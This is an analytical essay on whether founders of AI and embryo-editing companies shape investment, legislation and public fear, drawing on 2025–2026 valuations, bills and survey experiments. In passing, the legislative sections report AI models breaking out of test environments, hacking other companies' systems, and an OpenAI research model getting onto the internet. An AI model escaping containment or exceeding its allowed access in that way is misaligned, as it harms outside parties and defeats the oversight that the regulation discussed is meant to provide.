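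Some backers may not be looking for much of a return. *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (Alexander and Swetlitz, 2025) reported that early investors in another editing company, Bootstrap Bio, included advocates of higher birth rates. Two of them, Simone Collins and her husband, suggested that they cared more about the company succeeding than about making money, according to Jewish World Review's version of the story. People like them may be paying mainly for the vision, and we can learn little about what they will spend by calculating discounted profits.

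The order of events at Preventive also complicates the idea that a founder's vision summons the money:

- In 2024 Harrington wrote a blog post about embryo editing and its possible cost.
- In June 2025 Armstrong announced that he was looking for an investment in the field.
- That August, Harrington told NPR that his venture capital firm, SciFounders, was considering whether to help build such a company (Michigan Public, 2025).
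- In October he announced Preventive, with the money already raised.

Harrington's launch statement announced the investment, so it cannot have attracted that money. His earlier post or private conversations might have, but months before the launch Armstrong was already publicly looking for someone to back. A founder's vision can help investors find a team when they already believe in the idea.

Bootstrap Bio had a bolder public vision and less success. It wanted to make genetic technology as common as eyeglasses, and asked on its website why only the smart should have access to smart genes. Its founder, Chase Denecke, said it closed in late 2025 because it could not raise more money, according to a Financial Times report summarized in 凤凰网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026). Denecke thought few venture capitalists understood the technology or how it could become a business. Will Harborne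 of LongGame Ventures said ethical concerns made his firm unwilling to invest in embryo editing in the near future.

The contrast suggests that a more dramatic promise does not necessarily raise more money. But investors may have backed Harrington for his better scientific record rather than his caution. He trained in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, and had already founded a gene-editing company with her and two others, KTVU reported.

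Manhattan Genomics, Cathy Tie's first embryo-editing company, closed because she and her co-founder fell out over where it should operate. Tie says she returned all the capital to investors, so her promise to end genetic disease had attracted some money. The company does not appear to have closed because investors lost faith.

### How much AI sales can explain

AI companies have revenue, so analysts can estimate how much of their value depends on future growth. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, worked backward from the prices investors paid in the spring of 2026 to the sales that would justify them. OpenAI raised money in March at a valuation of $852 billion, when it was selling about $24 billion a year. Anthropic raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion, with annual sales above $47 billion.

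A simple calculation gives the value of those sales if they never grew by more than 2 percent a year:

value = annual sales × cash margin × 1.02 ÷ (discount rate − 0.02)

The cash margin is the share of sales left after all costs, including new computing capacity. The table uses Peterson's two main sets of assumptions: a 25 percent margin with a 15 percent annual discount rate, and a more favorable 40 percent margin with a 10 percent rate. The no-growth values come from the formula above, and the figures for sales needed in ten years are Peterson's.

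| | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $852 billion | $965 billion |
| Annual sales pace | $24 billion | $47 billion |
| Value without growth, 25% margin | $47 billion (6%) | $92 billion (10%) |
| Value without growth, 40% margin | $122 billion (14%) | $240 billion (25%) |
| Sales needed in ten years, 25% margin | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |
| Sales needed in ten years, 40% margin | $347 billion | $386 billion |

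Existing sales therefore account for between 6 and 25 percent of these valuations, and the rest depends on expected growth. Even these shares are generous, because they assume margins that neither company had shown it could sustain. Anthropic lost more than $8 billion from operations in 2025 on sales of nearly $4.6 billion. In Peterson's main calculation, about three quarters of each company's value comes from cash it would earn after the tenth year.

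Sales have grown since the spring, but so have valuations. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. In the autumn, OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.43 trillion. Annual sales of $50 billion, without growth, would account for 7 to 18 percent of that valuation. Peterson found that doubling the starting sales lowers the sales needed in ten years by only 2 to 3 percent.

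The companies have meanwhile promised to spend money they have yet to earn. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic has at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade, of which it must pay roughly 80 percent whether or not it uses the capacity. It would therefore owe most of the money even if customers spent much less than it expects. Spread evenly, the obligations come to about $52 billion a year, more than the company's annualized revenue in May. That would be about a quarter of its 2028 revenue if it meets its reported forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion.

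An investor could expect Anthropic to keep growing by extending its sales trend, without believing a founder's essay. Its reported annual sales pace rose from more than $5 billion in August 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026 and over $47 billion in May. Its valuation rose more slowly, so the ratio of valuation to annual sales fell from about 37 in September 2025 to 27 in February and at most 21 in May. If enthusiasm for the vision alone had driven the price, investors would probably have paid more for each dollar of sales over time.

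But investors cannot predict what will happen in ten years from a nine-month trend. To justify the spring valuations under Peterson's main assumptions, OpenAI's sales would have to grow by 49 percent a year for a decade and Anthropic's by 41 percent. Investors who expect such growth need some idea of what AI will be able to do in the 2030s and who will pay for it, and founders have been the most prominent source of those ideas.

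Even an accurate vision can be a poor reason to invest. If AI helps cure cancer, a drug company might keep nearly all the profit and pay the AI company only for using its model. Peterson found some signs that AI companies want a larger share. OpenAI's finance chief has proposed licensing deals and payment by results for scientific work, and Anthropic has bought a biotechnology start-up. OpenAI's GPT-5 also helped the biotechnology company Ginkgo cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent. Ginkgo sells a product based on that work, but neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI receives any of the revenue.

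### Visions and results arrive together

As with xenotransplantation, technical progress could have produced both the optimism and the investment. When a laboratory builds a much better model, its founder may write a more confident essay at the same time as journalists report on the model, customers buy more and investors offer a higher price. This could happen even if no investor had read the essay.

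Anthropic's funding shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a founder's vision from other reasons to invest. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay about the dangers of AI, and in February the company raised $30 billion at more than twice its September valuation. The essay may have advertised Anthropic's power, but sales had also nearly tripled since August, which could have been enough to attract investors. Cloud companies that invested had another motive, because they sell computing services to the laboratories they fund.

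Until recently nobody could test this closely, because private companies set a share price only when they raise money, often months apart. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 19, 2026. Researchers could now check how the price moves on days when Amodei publishes an essay and the company releases no model, results or customer news, and compare that with the shares of similar companies. A large movement would be hard to attribute to anything but the essay, though a small one would be hard to interpret because most buyers already know what he thinks.

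## Do founder visions steer regulators?

It is hard to tell whether a founder's warning prompted a bill. A bill can take a year to draft, many people write parts of it, and its sponsors may justify it with whatever is in the news that week. Investors' changes of mind are easier to date because they show up in share prices.

### How to trace influence

Dates can rule out some explanations, as they can with investment, but a founder who publishes an essay after a bill appears may have been making the same case to officials in private for months. The dates also have to be right, and Bareis and colleagues, for example, misdate the 2024 veto of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

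Shared wording is better evidence of influence than timing if the wording is unusual. Suppose half the drafters who had read a founder's essay would use a certain odd phrase, and one in a hundred of those who had not would think of it independently. By Bayes' rule, finding the phrase in a bill multiplies the odds that the drafter had read the essay by 50. A duty to report accidents is much weaker evidence. If 95 percent of drafters who had read the essay would include one, and so would 90 percent of those who had not, finding it raises the odds by only about 6 percent.

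The last check is whether something else at the time, such as an accident, an election or a rival's proposal, could explain what officials did. Even if they provably borrowed from a founder, they might have acted anyway. A founder may also get officials to talk about a danger without changing what any law requires, or reshape a bill that never passes.

### From the extinction statement to a veto

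The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement on May 30, 2023. On September 13, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She then proposed an international panel of AI experts like the one on climate change.

It is much less clear that the statement changed European law. The Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and parliamentary committees backed rules for large general-purpose models on May 11, 2023, 19 days before the statement and after ChatGPT had made such models famous. That month, Altman, who signed the statement, said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, though he soon backed away from this. The statement may have affected the rules on models with "systemic risk," which negotiators settled that autumn, but ChatGPT's fame could also explain those rules.

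In California, the Center for AI Safety provides the link between founders' visions and regulation. Its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest models assess their risks, adopt safeguards and submit to outside audits. Its drafters wrote about mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million rather than extinction.

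Companies whose leaders had signed the same sentence then disagreed about the bill. OpenAI and Google opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener accepted several, which weakened the bill by removing a proposed regulatory division and much of the state's power to sue a company before any harm occurred. This is the clearest case of company influence in the episode. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

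Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law by Wiener that mainly requires companies to disclose how they manage risk.

Federal drafters have since copied from SB 53. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found that they took some of the transparency rules in a federal draft "almost verbatim" from it. The FRONTIER Act, published in July by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), very likely borrowed California's definition of catastrophic risk too, since both cover an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. So people connected with the extinction statement helped start a line of legislation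 that reached Congress, but by then the drafters were copying California's lawyers rather than the founders.

### April to December 2026

The second sequence is more crowded:

- In April, Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking ability.
- On June 4, two members of the House released a draft of the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Anthropic published its own policy framework later that month.
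- On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, a model related to Mythos.
- On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported the same day on a separate bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in some emergencies.
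- On July 28, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.
- In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training after a research model got onto the internet.
- In early November, Democrats won both houses of Congress.
- On November 19, three House members outlined the SAFE AI Act.
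- On November 30, Amodei published his plan for legislation.
- By December 4, Congress had a draft of the SAFE AI Act, a revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3.

The staff letter came too late to start this process, since Congress already had a draft and two bills, but it is more explicitly linked to legislation than any other statement in the sequence. By the beginning of September, two House members had introduced a bill that "responds directly to" the letter, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The letter then had more than 1,300 signers, including chief executives and co-founders. The bill would have federal evaluators monitor how much AI research AI systems do on their own, but it would not limit the pace of that research.

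The best evidence about the June draft is Trahan's own account of why she supported it. According to Bullock, she wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking ability had motivated her. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Mythos may therefore have determined who joined the bill and when, but Obernolte had wanted a federal AI law before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of the model.

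### Amodei's plan and the December bills

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists the five principles of Amodei's plan: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies, a "speed limit" on self-improvement, and control of the industry's overall pace. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department.

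| | Amodei's plan | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Agencies or licensed third parties test models; evaluators work inside companies | Government evaluators work inside companies and test models | Independent organizations test models | Independent organizations test models |
| Power to stop a model | Government can block releases and internal training | Commerce secretary can block releases and order emergency halts | Developers need approval before release | Government can block dangerous models |
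| Self-improvement and pace | A waiting period, plus safety conditions that tighten as models improve | Regulator can require limits on capability growth, and human oversight | No direct limit | No direct limit |
| Stronger state laws | Mostly stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The plan and the bills are very similar, but most of what they share is older than the plan. The FRONTIER Act already included independent audits and incident reporting in July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Two bills from that month would have given the government emergency powers. Hashim and colleagues trace approval before release to the Trump administration's existing practice, which the MONITOR Act would in effect write into law.

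Amodei has a better claim to have influenced the proposals for evaluators inside AI companies. He proposed such evaluators in September, and within days Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them everywhere. Yet Schiff's own bill relies on independent organizations to test models. The SAFE AI Act, which he did not write, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, compares Amodei's proposal to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks, so lawmakers also had an older practice to copy.

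The White House took up the idea before Congress did. Amodei writes that its Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI chief executives signed, advocated similar steps across the industry. He has an interest in presenting his proposal as influential, but Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. None of the three bills, by contrast, is law.

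Amodei's plan and the SAFE AI Act both limit the pace of AI development, which is the most distinctive feature they share. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could require a company to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities." Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to tackle pacing directly. Its sponsors published their outline 11 days before Amodei's plan, so the plan did not prompt the bill, but Amodei's September essay or the staff letter could have. Amodei may equally have read the outline before he finished his plan.

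The two also differ in ways that matter to companies. The bill would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. Amodei says only that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, while he wants lawmakers to act quickly. Anthropic already waits 14 days before a new model may help improve later ones, and Amodei suggested the law might require 60 to 90 days.

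### The case for incidents

Officials may have been responding to what AI systems did rather than to what founders said about them. Statements by sponsors of the SAFE AI Act give this some support. Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her co-sponsor Don Beyer cited recent incidents and expert warnings. In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and accounts from whistleblowers.

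Incidents explain the government's June moves especially well. Bullock describes an administration that had dismissed national security worries about AI for months and changed course after Mythos. It ordered a voluntary testing program, then forced Fable 5 off the market over a vulnerability. Anthropic is unlikely to have asked for that removal. But officials knew about Mythos's abilities because Anthropic had announced them, in what was partly a demonstration and partly a founder's warning.

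The autumn events are harder to link to the legislation. CyberScoop reported on November 24 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, too late to explain the June and July bills. The escape of the OpenAI research model led to a pause that began on September 20, but according to Parekh the company disclosed the pause only at the end of November. Unless lawmakers heard about the escape some other way, it did not shape the SAFE AI outline. The incidents lawmakers cited had happened during the summer.

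An incident also does not determine how lawmakers should respond. After a model hacks another company, Congress could require better security for test environments, make the developer pay for the damage or limit how fast AI improves. No incident so far has involved AI improving itself out of human control, so the case for limiting the pace depends on a forecast that this could happen. Founders and their employees have been among the most prominent advocates of that forecast, but they did not originate it, since an open letter called for a six-month pause in March 2023.

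The election may also explain why the revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws alone. The July version overrode state laws on three specific functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Stanton that voters had shown they were "unhappy about AI." But the September coalition had asked Congress to let states go further, and so had Amodei.

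Incidents and the release of Mythos probably explain most of the urgency, while founders seem to have mainly influenced a few remedies. Early drafts of the SAFE AI Act would be the best test of that influence. If a draft from August already contains the limits on pace, they did not come from Amodei's September essay.

This attention has yet to produce a federal law. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that the Senate had three AI bills and no timetable for voting on any of them. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton that he expects Democrats to try to regulate AI and the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

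### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Large companies can cause it by asking for rules that they can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and a technology investor, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Axios reported in December 2026 that he had also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture.

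In 2025 Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements, and that Anthropic had supported the exemption. The July FRONTIER Act had similar tiers, and required an annual audit only if a company had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. Few start-ups would meet that test. In his September essay, Amodei listed regulatory capture among the accusations that Anthropic had been willing to face for advocating rules.

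The November plan includes terms that a company trying to capture its regulator would usually leave out. It would let states pass stricter laws, give companies no protection from lawsuits and allow officials to halt training at Anthropic itself. By then Amodei knew that officials might use such a power, because they had taken Fable 5 off the market in June. The proposal in an essay that OpenAI published the same day would burden a company less. It called for limits on superintelligence but, as Parekh notes, named no government role and no enforcement.

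Other parts of the plan would help Anthropic. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips for China and a crackdown on distillation, which is training one company's model on the outputs of another's. Both would hold back the Chinese developers whose models come closest to Anthropic's. A slower pace also favors whoever is ahead. Concern about favoring the leaders extends beyond opponents of regulation. Schiff, who wants strong rules, warned that regulation must not "lock in monopolies."

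Sacks is right that Anthropic could benefit from some of these rules. But regulatory capture also requires that officials give the company what it wants at the public's expense. So far they have withdrawn one of its models and passed none of its proposed legislation. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as "chilly." If one of the bills passes, the important details will be who pays for the evaluators, who appoints them, and whether a new company could afford to comply.

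### Which dangers get attention

Founders might also influence officials by shaping which problems seem to warrant a law. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that accounts of AI risk narrow the choices that governments consider. They compared one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, warns of extinction and wants governments to be able to halt AI development. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* treats regulation as the danger. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, puts marginalized communities first and supports refusing harmful systems.

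For each text they asked what future it describes, who wins and loses, what role science plays and how much control people have. They conclude that the first account leads to centralized control and the second to deregulation, while some critical scholars come to see reform as futile. They prefer practical rules that do not depend on any one prediction.

The comparison helps show what each camp leaves out, but it cannot show that governments listened, because Oldenburg and Papyshev read manifestos and did not follow any bill from proposal to vote. None of the three manifestos comes from the head of a frontier AI company. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that all three present AI's path as predetermined, which conflicts with their own description of the Distributed AI Research Institute as treating AI as something people can reshape or reject.

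Two bills in Congress offer some evidence for their idea. In June, the Great American AI Act had 45 sections, including some on schools and labor market data. By July, its sponsors had put forward the much narrower FRONTIER Act, which focused on catastrophic risk. A hiring program that wrongly rejected a million applicants would not meet that bill's definition of a catastrophe, because nobody would die and no property would be lost. The legislation therefore narrowed toward the dangers that founders stress most. However, the sponsors may simply have found a short bill easier to pass, and Schiff was still insisting in September that Congress deal with jobs, taxes and energy costs.

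### Embryo editing and embryo screening

The US restricts embryo editing through the FDA's application process for clinical trials. Anyone who wants to test a new treatment on people must first apply to the FDA, and the trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless it objects. In December 2015, Congress added a clause to the FDA's funding law that bars the agency from using its money to acknowledge any application for research in which an embryo is intentionally given a heritable genetic change. Such an application is treated as never received, so the 30 days never start and the trial cannot lawfully begin.

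The clause does not make embryo editing a crime or cover experiments that stay in the laboratory. Another spending clause, from 1996, denies federal money to research that creates or destroys embryos, but companies such as Preventive and Origin Genomics can lawfully do their research with private money.

The clause lapses unless Congress renews it each year. It was still in force when *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported on Origin Genomics on September 29, 2026, but the fiscal year ended the next day. The House bill for fiscal 2027 would renew the clause, and when Congress passes a temporary funding law instead, it normally keeps the previous year's conditions. The restriction therefore very probably still applies in December, though it now depends on this year's funding law rather than last year's.

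A founder did speak out before Congress first passed the clause. In March 2015 Edward Lanphier, founder of the gene-editing company Sangamo, and four colleagues published *Don't edit the human germ line* in Nature. Sangamo edited the cells of existing patients, and they warned that a public outcry over embryo editing could hold back such work. Lanphier therefore had a commercial reason to oppose embryo editing. But he and his colleagues called for a voluntary halt by scientists, and Congress went further. A month after the article appeared, Chinese researchers reported the first edits to human embryos, which may well have alarmed lawmakers more than the article did.

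Today's editing founders want Congress to drop the clause that stops the FDA from considering their evidence. If the clause were removed, the agency could still refuse every trial. Tie is counting on experimental results to persuade officials, but however good the results are, she needs to persuade Congress before the FDA can assess them. Neither her promise to end genetic disease nor the $30 million behind Preventive has yet led Congress to drop the clause.

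Companies that screen embryos sell polygenic scores without FDA approval. The agency has long done little to regulate most tests that laboratories design and run themselves. It adopted a rule in 2024 that might have brought embryo scores under review, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025. Federal certification of laboratories mainly covers whether they carry out tests properly, so a certified laboratory can read an embryo's DNA correctly and still sell a score that predicts very little.

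In *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, Martschenko and Trejo argue that the leading embryo-scoring companies are in the United States because it has no rules on polygenic selection. They note that Britain, Germany and France ban the practice, though with loopholes. They quote Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, who said people would be interested in a test that gave their child "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT." Each year, MIT admits roughly 1,300 students and about 3.6 million children are born in the United States. Even if every place went to an American, tripling an average child's chance would raise it from about 1 in 2,800 to 3 in 2,800.

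Sadeghi argues that parents should be allowed to see whatever a laboratory can read, which also supports leaving the present system alone. Siddiqui presents screening as disease prevention, which makes restrictions look harmful. A regulator could accept both arguments and still require companies to prove that their scores work. Companies that make greater claims will find this requirement harder to resist, because a test that can prevent disease or get a child into MIT seems important enough for the government to check. Screening founders may do better without the attention from lawmakers that editing founders need.

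## Do founder visions change what the public fears?

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on September 30 that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Founders had been warning of this since 2023, but the timing alone does not show that their warnings caused the concern. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded from a Politico poll the same month that the public had listened to the founders.

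But answers depend heavily on the question. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27 percent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). About nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely did not put AI in their top two. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, such as a house fire, and they can expect a disaster but care more about the price of food.

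Neither poll asked people where they got their opinions. To find out whether founders changed those opinions, we need to know how people judge risks in general, and what happens when researchers show a message to some people but not to others.

### How people judge a risk

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described studies in which people rated dozens of hazards, from nuclear power to bicycles, on several scales. Two qualities accounted for much of the variation in the ratings. One was dread, which is high when a danger seems uncontrollable, fatal to many people at once and imposed without consent. The other was unfamiliarity, which is high when a danger is new, invisible or slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both, although car accidents kill far more people.

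An AI that escapes human control would probably score high on both too. A faulty edit to an embryo's DNA probably would as well, because the child cannot consent and the harm might appear decades later. Embryo screening should seem less frightening, since it doesn't change the DNA and resembles tests that clinics have offered for years.

People who consider a technology useful also tend to consider it safe, even though many useful things are dangerous. Psychologists attribute this to a general good or bad feeling about the technology that influences both judgments. If they are right, a founder who promises cures can make AI seem safer without mentioning safety.

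People rely on trust when they cannot check a claim. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust should weaken founders' reassurances, but not necessarily their warnings. Some people will believe a warning because it seems to go against the speaker's interest. Others may find AI more frightening because they distrust the people in charge of it.

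### Do promises frighten people?

Brown's argument that hype raises hope and fear together conflicts with this research, which suggests that a promised benefit should calm people. For *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) collected relevant data by asking a representative sample of Germans and 119 academic AI experts about possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 of 71 developments for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. The abstract reports a public sample of 1,110, but the analysis uses 1,100.

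On a scale from −100 to +100, the public's average rating was 35 for risk and −5 for benefit, while the experts' was 19 for risk and 15 for benefit. Compared with the experts, the public also thought AI was much more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control. Both groups answered before the more capable models of 2025 and 2026 came out, so their answers are now mainly of historical interest. The experts were also a convenience sample, mostly from Germany, and half had five years' experience or less.

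The relationships between the ratings may have held up better over time than the averages. Among the public, the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.64, so people who saw more benefit in AI generally saw much less risk. This contradicts the idea that hope and fear rise together. However, people who saw more risk and people who saw more usefulness were both slightly more likely to expect the developments to happen. Brown may therefore be right that hope and fear both accompany a belief that the technology is powerful, but the link is weak.

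An experiment can show the direction of influence. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly gave each person an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. Among those given no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene.

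The optimistic statement, a promise of productivity and new jobs, reduced that share by 2.6 percentage points, while the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 points. The optimistic statement also made people slightly less likely to mention job losses when explaining their views, and the pessimistic one made them 12.1 points more likely. The balanced statement, which described both benefits and harms, raised demand for intervention by 4 points, so founders who promise and warn in the same essay may cause more alarm than reassurance.

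Battiston and colleagues attributed the statements, which were about work rather than extinction, to a fictitious politician. They measured the reaction within a single survey, whereas Brown described controversies in which opponents had years to answer a company's promises. His theory could still hold over that longer period.

The experiment also showed that opinions may lead to little action. About 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition on AI, but only around 3 percent signed one when they received a link. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points.

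### How a warning spreads

Few people read founders' essays. Most hear about them from journalists, campaigners, politicians and friends, who choose what to repeat and how alarming to make it sound. Roger Kasperson and colleagues called this process the social amplification of risk in a 1988 article. Each person or institution that passes on a message can amplify or dampen it, and the public's reaction can have further effects, such as lawsuits or a fall in property prices.

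Warnings from departing AI researchers can reach audiences of very different sizes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared three such posts. Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI's safety culture in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril," made when he left Anthropic in February 2026, reached about 1 million. Jacob Coxon's post that September passed 100 million within days, though Lichtenberg saw little new in the argument.

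Lichtenberg gives several reasons for the difference. Researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon, and senators from both parties responded within about 48 hours. Many Americans were already angry with the industry. Opposition to data centers became a majority view in polls in February and March, and by September 77 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried about electricity prices. People who resent an AI company for a higher power bill may be more willing to believe it is reckless in other ways.

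He also considers what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was right, and 100 million views do not mean 100 million people agreed.

A warning can also gain attention but lose credibility when people pass it on with a reason to discount it. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people dismissed his post as a communications blunder or as fear marketing before the company's share sale.

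Advocates can pay to reach more people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the campaign group ControlAI had received just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator got 1.6 million. Founders start with a much larger audience than ControlAI, but they still depend on others to reach people who do not follow technology news.

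### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and questions the connections between them. One version says that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract people from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. And even if the warnings attracted investment, people might still pay attention to bias.

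Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the warnings distract individuals. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total:

- On February 1, 2024, they recruited 3,000 Americans.
- On May 21, they recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- On June 13, they recruited 4,800 Americans.

Nobody took part more than once. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks, all about immediate risks or all about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

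In the first study, participants rated how likely AI was to cause various harms or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi then realized that this question might mix up a harm's likelihood with its severity, so in the second study they asked separately about the chance of each outcome within ten years and its impact if it occurred. The third study used all three questions.

The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed average ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

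| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 scale | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 scale | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

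An effect of 0.28 is modest, equal to the average change if 28 of every 100 readers raised their answer by one point and the rest kept theirs. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. Even if none were true, on average three or four would still pass the usual 5 percent test by chance.

If extinction warnings distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen, but only one did. In the second study, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. This drop did not recur in the third study. The figures Hoes and Gilardi report for that study imply a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 among those participants is unlikely. But the third study included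 only Americans, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read, but rated the two about equally serious if they happened. Fear of extinction had not replaced worry about jobs or bias. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. This statement is more cautious than the article's title and fits the evidence better.

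The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people care less about present harms, but they cannot show what happens after years of such headlines. Participants could also rate their concern about every risk a ten, whereas newspaper editors and legislative committees have limited space and time and must choose which risks to cover. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open its effect on institutions, funding and regulators.

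Congress may be an example. The House sponsors of a broad AI bill soon narrowed it to catastrophes, though perhaps only to help it pass. Researchers could test whether the same happened in newsrooms by comparing coverage of AI bias before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. They would need to measure both the number of articles on bias and their share of all AI coverage, because extinction stories could reduce the share even as general interest in AI increased the number.

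### Which warnings move people

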